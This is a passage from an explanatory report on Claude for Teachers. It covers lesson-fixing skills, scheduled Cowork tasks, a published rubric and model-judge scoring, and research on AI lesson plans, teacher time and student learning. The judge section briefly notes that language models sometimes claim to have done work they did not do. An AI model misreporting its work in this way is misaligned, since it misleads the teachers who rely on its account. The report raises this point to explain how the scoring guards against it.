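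A science or history teacher can still ask Claude for a short quiz, but shouldn't assume that it follows the same rules.

### Correcting an existing lesson

Learning Commons later published a skill for correcting lessons, called K-12 Fixing Lesson Plans. According to the Learning Commons release notes, Claude returns the whole lesson with the corrections made and a report on each correction. This would suit a teacher with an old worksheet that cites 4.OA.A.3 but contains only division exercises.

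Neither Anthropic nor Learning Commons has published anything showing that the skill is part of Claude for Teachers. Anthropic's August announcement names only the preparation and checking skills as new. Learning Commons credits Anthropic as a partner on the other four skills, but its entry for this one doesn't mention Anthropic.

A determined teacher could probably still add it, because Learning Commons explains how to install its skills in Claude Code, which comes with the account. Most teachers will find it easier to paste in the lesson and the full standard and ask Claude to list every mismatch before it changes anything. The list also helps the teacher notice if Claude rewrites a good activity.

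### What Cowork adds

In an ordinary chat, the teacher gives Claude material and gets an answer. Anthropic's *Introduction to Claude Cowork* explains that in Cowork, Claude can read, edit and create files on the teacher's computer. A teacher could keep the unit overview, the week's lessons and de-identified exit tickets in one folder, then ask Claude which mistakes from Tuesday recurred on Thursday and have it revise Friday's lesson.

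Cowork can also repeat a task on a schedule, such as the four o'clock review of exit tickets that Anthropic suggests. If the teacher chooses a folder on their computer, the task runs only while the computer is awake and the Claude app is open, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. For the task to run without the computer, the tickets have to be in the teacher's Claude account or in a service Claude can reach through a connector.

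If students answer on paper tickets, the teacher also has to read the answers and type in the counts, and could just as easily ask for the new plan then. The schedule saves more time if the answers are already digital, but Claude for Teachers has no student accounts and can't collect them itself.

Some partner tools fill this gap. Bent gave the example of Brisk, which can put an assessment into a Google Form and share it with a class. ASSISTments scores math problems automatically and has a free connector, according to its *From Lesson Planning to District Insights*. TeachFX works from recordings of lessons. In Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers in action*, an elementary teacher has Claude read each day's TeachFX recording, comment on the teaching and draft the next day's plan with support for English learners. This use requires a TeachFX account and the district's approval, because a recording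 can include students' voices and names.

Research gives some support to adjusting lessons in response to student data. *Ongoing teacher support for data-based individualization* found an average effect of +0.31 for students with academic difficulties. But the teachers in those studies also had continuing training and support, so the result may not carry over to a teacher who gets only a revised plan each evening.

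### What to check after an unattended run

When Claude works in a chat, the teacher can stop it after the first odd sentence. Nobody is there to do that at four o'clock, so the teacher should check several things before using the plan:

1. **The date of the tickets.** Cowork can repeat a task on weekdays, which aren't always school days. On a snow day, Claude could adapt the plan to the previous day's answers again. Put the date in each file name, tell Claude to stop if it finds nothing from that day, and pause the task before holidays.
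2. **The standards lookup.** If the teacher has set a connector tool to "Always ask," Claude may wait for permission or finish without the tool. The teacher could find no plan at all, or one that Claude wrote without looking anything up. The record of the run, under "Scheduled" in the sidebar, is the place to check.
3. **The counts.** Compare Claude's summary with a few tickets, especially blank ones and unusual answers. Claude can't tell whether a student left a ticket blank because of the mathematics or because the bell rang.
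4. **The size of the change.** If seven of 26 students said the baker could sell 8 full boxes, ten minutes on that mistake may be enough. A whole new lesson would hold up the other 19 and could push the class out of step with its curriculum.
5. **Anything that affects particular students.** Learning Commons warns against using the skills' output for grading or placement without human review. The teacher should decide who gets which worksheet, and should require approval for any tool that can send work to students or messages to parents.

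## Checking a lesson plan before using it

A lesson plan from Claude can look finished and still contain a mistake that spoils the lesson. Learning Commons and Anthropic test for some of these mistakes with a rubric they wrote together, a list of criteria that each plan either passes or fails. Learning Commons publishes the rubric so that anyone can score a plan the same way. But the two organizations designed it to test a skill over many requests, so a teacher checking a single plan before class needs a different set of checks.

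### What the rubric covers

The criteria fall into four groups. According to Learning Commons, the first two measure a plan's quality and the other two measure whether a real teacher could use it.

| Group | Examples of what a pass requires |
|---|---|
| Pedagogy | The plan connects the day's goal to earlier and later learning, and prepares the teacher for likely mistakes |
| Rigor | The work stays at grade level, and at least one task makes students explain their thinking |
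| Output and formatting | The documents are a suitable length, and the teacher's notes stay out of the student materials |
| Model scaffolding | Claude asks for missing information before it writes, produces student materials without a reminder and offers useful next steps |

The last group, "Model scaffolding", covers how Claude behaves in the conversation. An excellent plan can lose marks there if Claude guessed the length of the lesson instead of asking.

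An evaluator scores every plan against a shared list of criteria, then against a list for the plan's subject. The failures in this table are invented examples.

| Subject | What a pass requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The problems cover the full range of structures and numbers in the standard, and students discuss their methods | Every problem on remainders has an answer that students round up |
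| English | Teaching follows the science of reading, with no three-cueing through second grade | A note tells the teacher to have a child who is stuck on "pony" look at the picture |
| Science | The plan labels all three kinds of learning goal in the Next Generation Science Standards, and students investigate, write and reason with numbers | The only goal in a lesson about a puddle is "understand evaporation" |
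| Social studies | Questions work through the sources before students argue a position | Students debate the abolitionists' methods before they ask who wrote the speech |

Some criteria apply only to specified lessons, such as those for kindergarten through fifth grade, or English lessons for eighth grade and above. The evaluator skips a criterion that doesn't apply instead of failing the plan. For example, a rule about teaching six-year-olds to read shouldn't affect the result for a high school lesson on *Macbeth*.

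The rubric for short mathematics checks has a fifth group, which Learning Commons uses to test whether Claude drew on Knowledge Graph. Reviewers could apply the same group to lesson plans, because a plan can look well sourced even if only its standard came from Knowledge Graph.

### How a model judge scores a plan

A person can apply the rubric, but Learning Commons uses a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Its *Evaluating outputs* gives the judge's full instructions. The judge receives the lesson documents, Claude's final message to the teacher and the criteria. For each criterion, it returns a pass or fail and a one-sentence explanation.

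A plan that only partly meets a criterion fails it. A plan that quotes the standard in full at the top but paraphrases it on the worksheet gets the same mark as a plan with no standard. This is harsh, but it leaves less room for argument than a scale from 0 to 3.

The judge assesses Claude's conduct from the message and everything else from the documents. This is a sensible precaution because language models sometimes describe work they haven't done. If Claude says it included an answer key but didn't, the plan gets no credit for one.

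The scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a skill. Learning Commons keeps earlier scores as a baseline and compares new scores with them whenever the system changes. Suppose 46 of the plans for 50 test requests met the criterion on misconceptions before a change to the skill, and 31 met it afterward. The developers would know the change had made that part of the plans worse, even if better formatting had kept the overall score steady. Learning Commons therefore advises developers to track each criterion separately over many requests rather than rely on a total.

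Developers can't learn from a baseline whether the plans were good in the first place. If one plan in ten had a wrong answer before the change and one in ten still does, the comparison will show no problem.

Learning Commons and Anthropic have published the criteria and the judge's instructions, but no scores. There is no public figure for how many of Claude's plans pass, how they compare with ChatGPT's or a textbook's, or how much the connector improves them. In late November 2026, Learning Commons still described the release of its full testing system as a plan for a later date.

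### An example: scoring the remainder lesson

Suppose a judge scores the 45-minute lesson on remainders against 20 criteria (the number and the results are invented). Four don't apply because they are for other grades or for classes that use a particular published curriculum.

| Group | Criteria | Skipped | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogy | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rigor | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
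| Output and formatting | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Model scaffolding | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

The lesson passes 14 of the 16 criteria that apply, for a score of 87.5%. Counting the skipped criteria as failures would lower the score to 70%, and counting them as passes would raise it to 90%.

In this example, the lesson fails two criteria. It doesn't cover all of 4.OA.A.3, the grade 4 standard on multistep word problems, though the teacher asked for only part of that standard. Claude also ended its message with "Let me know if you need anything else" instead of suggesting a useful next step. Neither failure would harm the class, and Learning Commons warns that a failed criterion doesn't make a plan bad.

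Suppose the exit ticket asks how many full boxes of 8 a baker can sell from 60 muffins, and the answer key gives 8 instead of 7. A teacher who marks quickly from this key will mark down the students who understood the lesson and give credit to those who always round up. The teacher could then plan to reteach the wrong students the next day.

The lesson could still score 87.5% because it still quotes the standard in full, gives each phase a time and makes students explain their reasoning. The judge might notice the error while checking something else, but Learning Commons' description of the four groups doesn't mention a check that every answer is right. Adding that check would lower the score only to 14 out of 17, or about 82%, because every criterion counts the same.

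In the scoring guides for edTPA, an assessment of trainee teachers in the US, certain faults automatically lead to the lowest score on a rubric. The guides also define significant content inaccuracies as flaws that will lead to misunderstanding and reteaching, and the muffin key fits that description. A teacher can likewise treat a plan with a wrong answer as unfinished, however good the rest of it is.

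### How well model judges agree with experts

A passing mark from a model judge is more useful if a good teacher would have given it too. *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agreed with model judges on 12 science units from OpenSciEd and other well-regarded programs. Three models scored each unit from 0 to 3 on nine items from EQuIP, a rubric for materials based on the Next Generation Science Standards. The models also explained their scores and suggested improvements. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each of the 324 results.

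On average, the experts agreed with 69.6% of the scores, 86.1% of the reasons and 82.5% of the suggestions. The models differed widely:

| Model | Average score given | Agreement with scores | Agreement with reasons | Agreement with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |

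Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers deliberately chose high-quality units, and Gemini gave nearly all of them the top score on nearly every item. Automatically giving every unit full marks might have worked about as well. So the study can't show whether any of these models would catch a bad lesson, which is the main reason to use a judge. The experts also saw each model's score and argument before deciding, so they may have agreed with some scores they wouldn't have given themselves.

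Claude's scores were much lower, and the experts rejected most of them but accepted most of its reasons. Claude seems to have noticed real weaknesses but deducted too many points for them. A teacher who asks a model to review a plan therefore has good reason to read the comments and ignore the score.

In *SciEval*, an overlapping team (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) built a larger test from 273 science lessons, each scored on 13 criteria. Two trained researchers converted official EQuIP reviews of whole units into scores for single lessons. On the first 29 lessons, they gave the same score only 60.6% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.23. After two meetings to settle what the criteria meant, they rescored the same lessons and agreed 89.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72.

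None of the models the team tested performed strongly. The best was a small open model from the Qwen family. Training it on the experts' scores improved its scoring by up to 11%, but it got no better at finding the evidence for a score in the lesson. Li and colleagues chose small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their results are weak evidence about the best judges available in late 2026. The disagreement between the two researchers is probably the more lasting finding. If specialists need meetings to agree on what a criterion means, a one-line criterion in a model's instructions will also be open to interpretation.

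SciEval has few bad lessons too. Only 6.5% of the scores were "inadequate," not counting criteria for which the researchers found no evidence in a lesson.

*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 human experts and four model judges scored answers to four teaching tasks, including planning a lesson that combined subjects. The experts didn't know which model had produced each answer. The judges ranked the answers in broadly the same order as the experts, but GPT-4.1 scored generously and Claude Sonnet 4 strictly. Showing the judges examples that experts had scored brought their average scores about 30% closer to the experts'.

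The model judges were also far more consistent than the people. When a judge scored the same answer ten times, its scores barely changed. This makes model judges well suited to comparisons with a baseline, where a consistent bias matters less because it affects both sets of scores. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. In one tutoring task, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the problem, and most of the other judges marked its answer down heavily. Gemini gave its own answer 4.008 out of 5, the highest score from any judge and slightly above the experts' average.

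The judges in these studies are all models more than a year old, and newer ones may agree with experts more often. But they could still favor their own work, and doing better on good lessons wouldn't show that they can spot bad ones.

### What follows for a rubric from the product's makers

Anthropic and Learning Commons wrote both the instructions Claude follows and the criteria for scoring its lesson plans. For example, Claude has to quote the standard in full, and it passes a criterion by doing so. A high pass rate would mainly show that Claude follows its instructions. Developers need to know this, and testing software against its own specification is normal, but it isn't evidence that the lessons work in a classroom.

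Learning Commons' criteria are fairly conventional, which counts in their favor. EdReports' *Math K-8 Evidence Guide 2.0* (2025) has reviewers check whether published materials give all students extensive grade-level work that meets the full intent of the standards. The Texas Education Agency's *Local Classroom Review Rubric* (2025) covers whether an assignment lets students explain or justify ways to solve a problem and whether it includes different representations of the mathematics. Learning Commons has similar criteria for each, so it doesn't seem to have written a rubric that only its own product could pass.

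The bigger weakness is that Learning Commons doesn't name the model it uses to score plans against the rubric. If that model is Claude, it may miss the mistakes it made when writing the plan, and it may give higher scores to its own style. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, though both models could make the same mistake.

Learning Commons already has a better method for some of its other tools. *About evaluators* describes how it works with outside specialists, and uses datasets of their judgments, to build software that assesses AI-written educational text. For lesson plans, Learning Commons says that expert practitioners helped refine the skills, but it doesn't report how often its judge agrees with them.

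The open rubric makes an independent test fairly easy. Researchers could mix Claude's plans with published lessons and with plans that contain deliberate errors, then have teachers score them all without knowing where they came from. Reporting how often the judge agreed with the teachers on each criterion would show which of its passing marks to trust. The judge should be good at checking whether a plan contains the exact text of a standard. It is harder to decide whether a hint gives away too much of the thinking, and experienced teachers might disagree about that.

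Until someone runs such a test, a teacher can still use a model for a second opinion. It's best to start a new conversation, preferably with another company's model that the school allows, and attach the plan without the answer key. The teacher can then ask the model to solve every problem and list anything that contradicts the standard, quoting each passage. This will catch some mistakes, but the teacher still has to do the checks below.

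### An order of checks for teachers

The first checks are for faults that can make a whole plan unusable. A teacher who finds one should have Claude fix it before spending time on the rest.

1. Compare the standard in the plan with the state's own document, then read the exit ticket. If students could answer the exit ticket without doing what the standard describes, the lesson has drifted. In a lesson on interpreting remainders, the sign would be a final question that says only "60 ÷ 8 = ?" A lesson can also take on too much, which usually shows up as several goals with one short task for each.

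2. Work out every answer without looking at the key, including the examples, the sample student answers and any extra questions for advanced students. The obvious sign of a fault is a different answer. The less obvious one is a question with two reasonable answers. "How many full boxes can the baker sell?" gives 7, but "How many boxes does the baker need?" gives 8 if every muffin has to go in a box. If Claude revises the question, check the key again. Also check that any new numbers still leave a remainder.

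3. Check the facts and find the sources. For the grade 8 lesson on abolition, look up the Frederick Douglass speech in a library or archive collection and compare the wording, date and place. A quotation that fits the lesson perfectly but appears nowhere else may be invented. So may the newspaper report of the same meeting, if the plan gives a headline but no date or page. In science, try the demonstration beforehand with the school's own equipment. A wrong quantity or a missing step will often show up only then.

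4. Put the plan between the previous lesson and the next one. Look for a word, symbol or method that students haven't met, especially in the first example, where Claude may have assumed that they know it. Then check whether the plan gives away something that students are supposed to discover later. In the class that was folding paper strips to add fractions, the sign would be a box at the top of the worksheet with the rule for finding a common denominator.

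5. Add up the minutes, then do the longest student task with a pencil and time it. Students will need longer. The phases of the remainder lesson fill all 45 minutes, with nothing left for a late start or a good question. A plan is also too full if students have to write on several pages in one short phase, or if the exit ticket depends on a discussion that will probably run over. Decide before class what to leave out, and protect the part that teaches the main idea.

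6. Think about what this particular class will find hard. Claude's list of misconceptions describes students in general, while the teacher has seen yesterday's work. The plan has a gap if it gives no response to the wrong answer the teacher most expects. Read the worksheet as a student who is still learning English would, because a long story can hide a calculation that the student is able to do. If students do get stuck, the teacher should have one question ready that helps them continue without giving them the answer.

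## What studies show about quality, time and learning

Researchers have mostly studied quality, time and learning separately, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others. Claude could write a lesson plan that experts admire and save the teacher half an hour without helping students learn more. None of the studies below tested Claude for Teachers, and few tested lesson planning.

### How good AI-written plans are

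The first studies of AI lesson plans mostly examined the plans' content. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) summarizes several. Baytak (2024) examined 18 seventh-grade plans from ChatGPT and Gemini and found clear goals and a logical order of activities, but the goals were narrower than New Jersey's standards. Powell and Courchesne (2024) found factual errors and invented resources in first-grade science plans. Dornburg and Davin (2025) tried five increasingly specific prompts for foreign-language lessons. With the vaguer prompts, ChatGPT sometimes left out any check of what students had learned, and its activities often didn't get more demanding as the lesson went on. Those models are long out of date, so these faults are more useful as a checklist than as a description of what Claude does now.

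Liu then compared five newer models. Each wrote a 60-minute high school lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum, three times, from prompts that contained the same information under different headings. One prompt, for example, was organized by task, audience and goal (TAG), and another by role, action, context and execution (RACE). Software scored the 15 plans on four measures:

- **Reading level** is the US school grade needed to read the text, based on the length of sentences and words.
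- **The error index** adds two points for each major error and one for each minor error. Leaving out an expected equation or constant counts as a minor error.
- **Similarity to standards** compares the meaning of the plan's goals with the relevant Next Generation Science Standards, from 0 to 1. Liu treats anything below 0.20 as weak.
- **Level of thinking** scores the main verb in each goal from 1 (remember) to 6 (create).

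| Model | Reading level | Error index | Similarity to standards | Level of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10.9 | 2.50 | 0.063 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.9 | 2.67 | 0.110 | 2.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6 | 2.83 | 0.061 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.0 | 2.33 | 0.061 | 1.58 |
| Grok 4 | 13.3 | 2.00 | 0.092 | 1.78 |

Claude's lesson plans scored at a grade 19.9 reading level, well into graduate school, but they are written for teachers, and their layout may have inflated the score. The formula adds almost eight grades for every 20 words added to the average sentence, and a long list without full stops can count as one sentence. Testing the student worksheets would have been more useful.

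None of the plans contained a factual error, although Liu calls the error index a measure of hallucination, meaning made-up content. All the points came from omissions, such as Planck's constant, which the prompts hadn't asked for. The differences between prompts were also too small to support Liu's advice to use RACE, which averaged 2.20 against 2.30 for TAG, a total difference of half a point across five plans.

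The result on standards is more relevant to Claude for Teachers. All three of Claude's plans cited the science standards without being asked, and Claude's similarity score of 0.110 was the highest, though still weak on Liu's own scale. Either Claude cited standards that its goals didn't closely follow, or the software was poor at recognizing a match. Someone would have to read the plans to tell which, and no teacher scored them.

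Most of the goals were for students to remember or understand something, and none were for them to create anything. The verb in a goal is a rough guide to how hard a lesson is, since a lesson that aims to "describe" something can include a demanding discussion. Still, teachers can act on this finding more easily than the others, by asking for a task in which students have to compare or justify. The lesson planning skill in Claude for Teachers already requires at least one task of this kind.

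The study covers one physics topic, and its dates are inconsistent. Liu says the models wrote the plans in June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The study is useful for finding questions to ask about a plan, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

### Whether the database and skills improve the plans

Sandra Liu Huang of Learning Commons told Langreo that internal research by Learning Commons and Anthropic found language models more useful when they had access to Knowledge Graph. The results are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was, which subjects it covered or who judged it.

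The improvement is probably larger in mathematics than in social studies, where the database has little beyond the text of the standards. Researchers could easily check this by sending each request twice, with the connector on and off, and having teachers compare the two plans without knowing which was which.

The skills need a separate test because written instructions can make a model's work better or worse. A skill may replace an approach that already worked, or give a weaker model more rules than it can follow, so the same skill can help one model and hurt another. A rubric that matches the skill's own instructions won't reliably show whether the skill helped or hurt.

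Drew Bent of Anthropic said on a podcast that a big challenge in building skills is knowing whether they make the model better or worse. He said the company published its rubrics partly so that teachers and developers could see how it defines good teaching and disagree. That would be an equally good reason to publish the scores.

### Riley's civil rights lesson

In the best-known outside test of Claude for Teachers, Benjamin Riley asked for a civil rights lesson and found the resulting plan bland. In his essay for Cognitive Resonance, he calls this one of his favorite test tasks and says an educator helped him get access.

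Riley has given other tools the same task, so he knows better than most first-time users what they usually produce. His result shows that Claude for Teachers can produce a generic lesson even with the skills and database that Anthropic presents as a way to prevent one.

One lesson can't show how often the plans are bland. If only one in 20 were, a single request would still have a 5% chance of producing one. Riley also knew which product he was testing and already doubted its purpose. He doesn't identify an activity or question that would fail in class, and another reader might have found the same plan ordinary but usable.

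His topic was also a hard one for the product, since the database contains no social studies lessons or misconceptions. A mathematics lesson might have impressed him more, but his result still matters to history teachers. Repeating the test with 20 topics and several tools, with teachers judging the lessons without knowing which tool wrote them, would settle most of the argument.

### How much time AI saves

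The best evidence on planning time comes from England. Roy and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers of students aged about 11 to 13, in 68 schools. For ten weeks, teachers chosen at random could prepare lessons with ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while the others prepared without AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT group spent about 30% less time on lessons and resources, saving around 25 minutes a week. Experts who rated the lessons without knowing which group they came from found no detectable difference in quality.

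Over a 36-week school year, 25 minutes a week adds up to 15 hours. That is a useful saving, but it won't free many teachers from working in the evenings. The two figures imply that teachers without ChatGPT spent only about 80 minutes a week on this preparation, so the trial can't show whether someone who plans for ten hours a week would save three hours.

The share of lessons for which teachers used ChatGPT fell from 39% to 29% during the trial, while the time saved rose from 27% in the first five weeks to 31% in the last five. Fesler and colleagues suggest that teachers learned where ChatGPT was most useful. That may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation if all lessons took equally long to prepare, because eliminating preparation for 29% of lessons would save only 29% of the time. Teachers may have used ChatGPT for the lessons that took longest, or reused what it wrote.

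Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who updated the Stanford review in November 2026, add that the English teachers used AI mainly to create questions and quizzes. Claude for Teachers writes the whole lesson, which could save more time but leaves the teacher more to check.

The updated review covers 12 studies of AI tools for educators that met its standard for showing cause and effect. None of them measured how long US teachers spend planning lessons. In the closest new US study, university teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave students better feedback, and nearly twice as much of it, in the same amount of time.

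Teachers may also spend the time they save on other work. In a Brazilian trial of software that gave students feedback on their essays, teachers worked as many hours at home as before but discussed more essays with students individually. That use of the time is close to what Anthropic says it wants.

Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder (2024) argue in *The Teacher's Knapsack* that teachers gain most when they replace some of their tasks with different ones. A teacher who has Claude write the usual worksheet saves the time it takes to write one. If Claude instead supplies three sample answers for the class to debate, the teacher might not need a worksheet that day.

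Teachers' beliefs about AI are a different kind of evidence. The OECD (2026) reports that 57% of lower secondary teachers think AI helps with writing or improving lesson plans, but only 37% had used it in their work in 2024. Many of those who consider it helpful had therefore probably not used it at work. The survey question also didn't measure time.

Some users say that checking AI's work takes up the time it saves. In Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), a teacher named Purcell says that finding the mistakes in AI-written mathematics questions is such a nuisance that she "might as well just write the question myself." Her objection is fair for simple questions, which take a minute to write and almost as long to check. AI is more likely to save time on a set of diagrams or three versions of a reading passage, which take much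 longer to make than to check.

### The studies behind Anthropic's claim about learning

When it launched Claude for Teachers, Anthropic wrote that early evidence was mixed for AI tools used by students, but that tools for teachers "can strengthen instructional practice and improve student outcomes." According to EdSurge, the company cited Stanford research. The likeliest source is the review by Fesler and colleagues, which had drawn the same contrast four months earlier. It includes eight studies of tools for educators:

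| Tool | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors during a session | 900 tutors and 1,800 students in the US | Students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic |
| LearnLM, which drafts messages for tutors to approve | 165 students in the UK | Students were 5.5 points more likely to solve problems on later topics |
| Weekly reports on each student's progress | 234 home tutors and 2,220 students in South Korea | Students did better on assessments |
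| Smart glasses that show teachers which students are stuck | 8 teachers and 286 students in the US | Struggling students learned more |
| Automated feedback on essays | About 19,000 students in Brazil | Students' writing improved |
| TeachFX, which analyzes recordings of lessons | 369 mathematics and science teachers in the US | Teachers asked 20% more questions that probe students' thinking |
| M-Powering Teachers, which gives feedback on online lessons | 414 instructors on a US-based platform | Instructors built on students' ideas 10% more often |
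| ChatGPT for lesson preparation | 259 teachers in England | Teachers spent about 30% less time preparing |

The first five studies found that students learned more, but none tested lesson planning. Three were about tutoring, one was about helping teachers decide which students to help during class, and one was about giving students feedback on their writing. The only study of lesson preparation measured time and quality, and the review reports no results for students from that study.

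Tutor CoPilot has perhaps the strongest result. When a student made a mistake, it suggested what an expert might say next, and the tutor decided what to send. The benefit rose to 7 percentage points for students whose tutors were less experienced and 9 for those whose tutors were lower-rated. Writing tomorrow's lesson is quite different, because Claude can't see a student's mistake as it happens.

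In the LearnLM trial, expert tutors could rewrite each of the AI's messages until they would have been happy to send it themselves. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, students tutored this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. The trial was small, and a tutor who approves one message at a time supervises the AI much more closely than a teacher who skims a five-page plan.

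The TeachFX study is relevant to teachers who connect that tool to Claude. It shows that automated feedback can change how people teach, but it doesn't show that plans based on the feedback would improve learning.

Anthropic's claim is therefore accurate about AI tools for teachers in general, and the company presented better outcomes as the product's aim. But readers of an announcement about a lesson planner could easily assume the evidence was about lesson planning.

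Research on tutoring supports Anthropic's decision to build for adults. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes another Stanford review, which found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors. Results for tutoring by AI alone were much less convincing, partly because students didn't use it. In two of the trials, 40% to 47% of students never opened the platform.

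A large university trial also suggests that instructors can improve on ready-made tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a three-semester trial of 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Students did better on supervised, in-person exams. Because the tools were for university students, the trial only indirectly supports letting schoolteachers shape how Claude works for their classes.

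A smaller study by Karaman and Göksu (2024), summarized by Liu, comes closer to what Claude for Teachers does. It compared 24 third graders taught from ChatGPT's plans with 15 taught from teachers' plans over a five-week mathematics unit. The average score rose from 38.4 to 61.2 in the ChatGPT group and from 34.0 to 55.3 in the other. Liu concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective, but 39 students are too few to establish that. The researchers also didn't assign students at random, so a more engaging teacher in one group could account for the result.

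The other finding is about using student work to adjust teaching, as Claude does when it reviews exit tickets. Walker and colleagues describe a US trial in which some teachers received AI summaries of assignment results, with common learning gaps and suggestions for what to review. Their students started and completed more assignments, but average scores didn't improve. Completing more work is a real achievement, though it doesn't show that the suggested teaching helped.

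### The trial that found harm

In June 2026, a month before Anthropic made its claim, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a paper on a large trial with a much less encouraging result. They gave some teachers at a chain of middle and high schools in Turkey an AI tool for a range of teaching tasks and left the others to work as usual.

FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that the trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in private schools. The tool was based on ChatGPT and customized for Turkey's national curriculum. Teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

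| Outcome | Change | Where a typical student would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation, all students | −0.11 standard deviations | 46th percentile |
| Exam results, all students | No significant change | About the same |
| Exam results, students of lower-performing teachers | −0.129 | 45th percentile |
| Confidence, students of lower-performing teachers | −0.183 | 43rd percentile |

The figures for lower-performing teachers come from Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*. The last column shows where a student in the middle of the comparison group would end up after a drop of that size. None of the drops is large, but they appeared within ten weeks.

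FutureEd explains that the researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks. Outside examiners set the final exams, so stricter marking by those teachers can't explain the lower results. For students of stronger teachers, Kirschner reports no reliable harm and perhaps a small benefit.

The researchers' best clue to the cause is how teachers used the tool. About two-thirds of the conversations asked for finished materials, and far fewer dealt with misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The median conversation had two prompts from the teacher. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft, while weaker ones used it with little change. He also thinks lessons lost the teacher's voice and became duller. Neither explanation is proven, because the researchers didn't watch lessons or analyze the materials.

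Cassie Creswell of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy offers another possible reason for students to lose motivation. She told Straight Arrow that teachers damage trust when they use AI to write assignments but call it cheating when students do the same. Lost trust can't easily explain the Turkish result, since the researchers didn't tell students that their teachers were using AI. Students may have guessed, or they may have found the lessons less interesting. Her objection could matter more in a school where students know their teachers use AI.

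The trial has limits. Many students scored near the top of the exams, which makes differences harder to see. The teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool they liked, so the trial measured the effect of adding this particular tool. It also tested a tool built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in one country's private schools.

Claude for Teachers differs from the Turkish tool in ways that could help. Its skill instructs Claude to prepare teachers for specific mistakes and to explain which parts of a lesson to keep, and newer models write better material. But matching the Turkish tool to the national curriculum didn't prevent the harm. Claude's instructions also don't guarantee that a teacher will read the plan closely, especially since the skill is designed to deliver finished documents in Claude's first reply.

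In the Tutor CoPilot study, by contrast, the students of the least experienced and lowest-rated tutors gained the most. Walker and colleagues say the studies can't show which difference between the tools mattered. One likely reason is that the tools required different amounts of judgment. A tutor had to assess one short suggestion about a mistake on the screen, while a teacher had to find the weak parts of a full set of lecture notes alone, which is hardest for those who most need help.

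According to the abstract by Sungu and colleagues, teachers who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. Schools that survey teachers soon after introducing Claude may therefore get more optimistic answers than they would a year later.

### Will new teachers still learn to plan?

Martina Meijer, an elementary school teacher in Brooklyn with 18 years' experience, thinks Claude takes over a part of the job that teachers need to do themselves. She told Straight Arrow that "the act of writing the lesson plan is the lesson," because it makes a teacher think about their actual students. Kirschner argues similarly that teachers come to know their subject and their students by choosing examples and anticipating misunderstandings.

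Kirschner applies the argument equally to scripted textbooks and lessons prepared by a colleague, so the problem isn't limited to AI. Many teachers use published lessons and still teach well, because they work through the problems and think about where their students will get stuck. A new teacher could do the same with a plan from Claude. The danger is that this thinking seems already done, because Claude's plan includes a tidy list of misconceptions and a response to each.

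Anthropic says it doesn't want teachers to leave planning to Claude. A spokesperson told Straight Arrow that the company had designed its workflows "to keep teachers in the loop." Anthropic's data show that educators more often worked alongside Claude when designing lessons, and more often handed routine administration over completely. This is some evidence that they don't leave lesson planning entirely to Claude, but the data include university lecturers, who know their subjects well. The Turkish schoolteachers, with their two prompts per conversation, behaved quite differently.

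The rehearsal skill is a better answer, because the teacher has to interpret student work first. Dora Demszky, a Stanford researcher who has studied automated feedback for teachers, warns in Fesler and colleagues' review that automating teachers' tasks could erode their skills. She says her team instead builds tools that help teachers learn. But the rehearsal skill is optional, and a teacher short of time is more likely to ask for the finished plan.

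Fesler and colleagues found that current research doesn't show whether AI tools build lasting teaching skills or create dependence. A direct test would follow new teachers for a year, some planning with AI and some without, then ask all of them to plan and teach a lesson unaided. Measuring time saved wouldn't reveal a loss of skill, because a teacher who has stopped thinking about the lesson will also finish sooner.

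Until there is such a test, a new teacher has good reason to do part of the work before opening Claude. For the lesson on remainders, that could mean solving the bus problem, writing down three wrong answers students might give, and deciding how to respond to each. The teacher can then use Claude's list to check their own thinking. This preparation takes about ten minutes per lesson, and the English teachers saved only 25 minutes a week, so it makes sense to do it for one or two important lessons a week.

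### Staff or software

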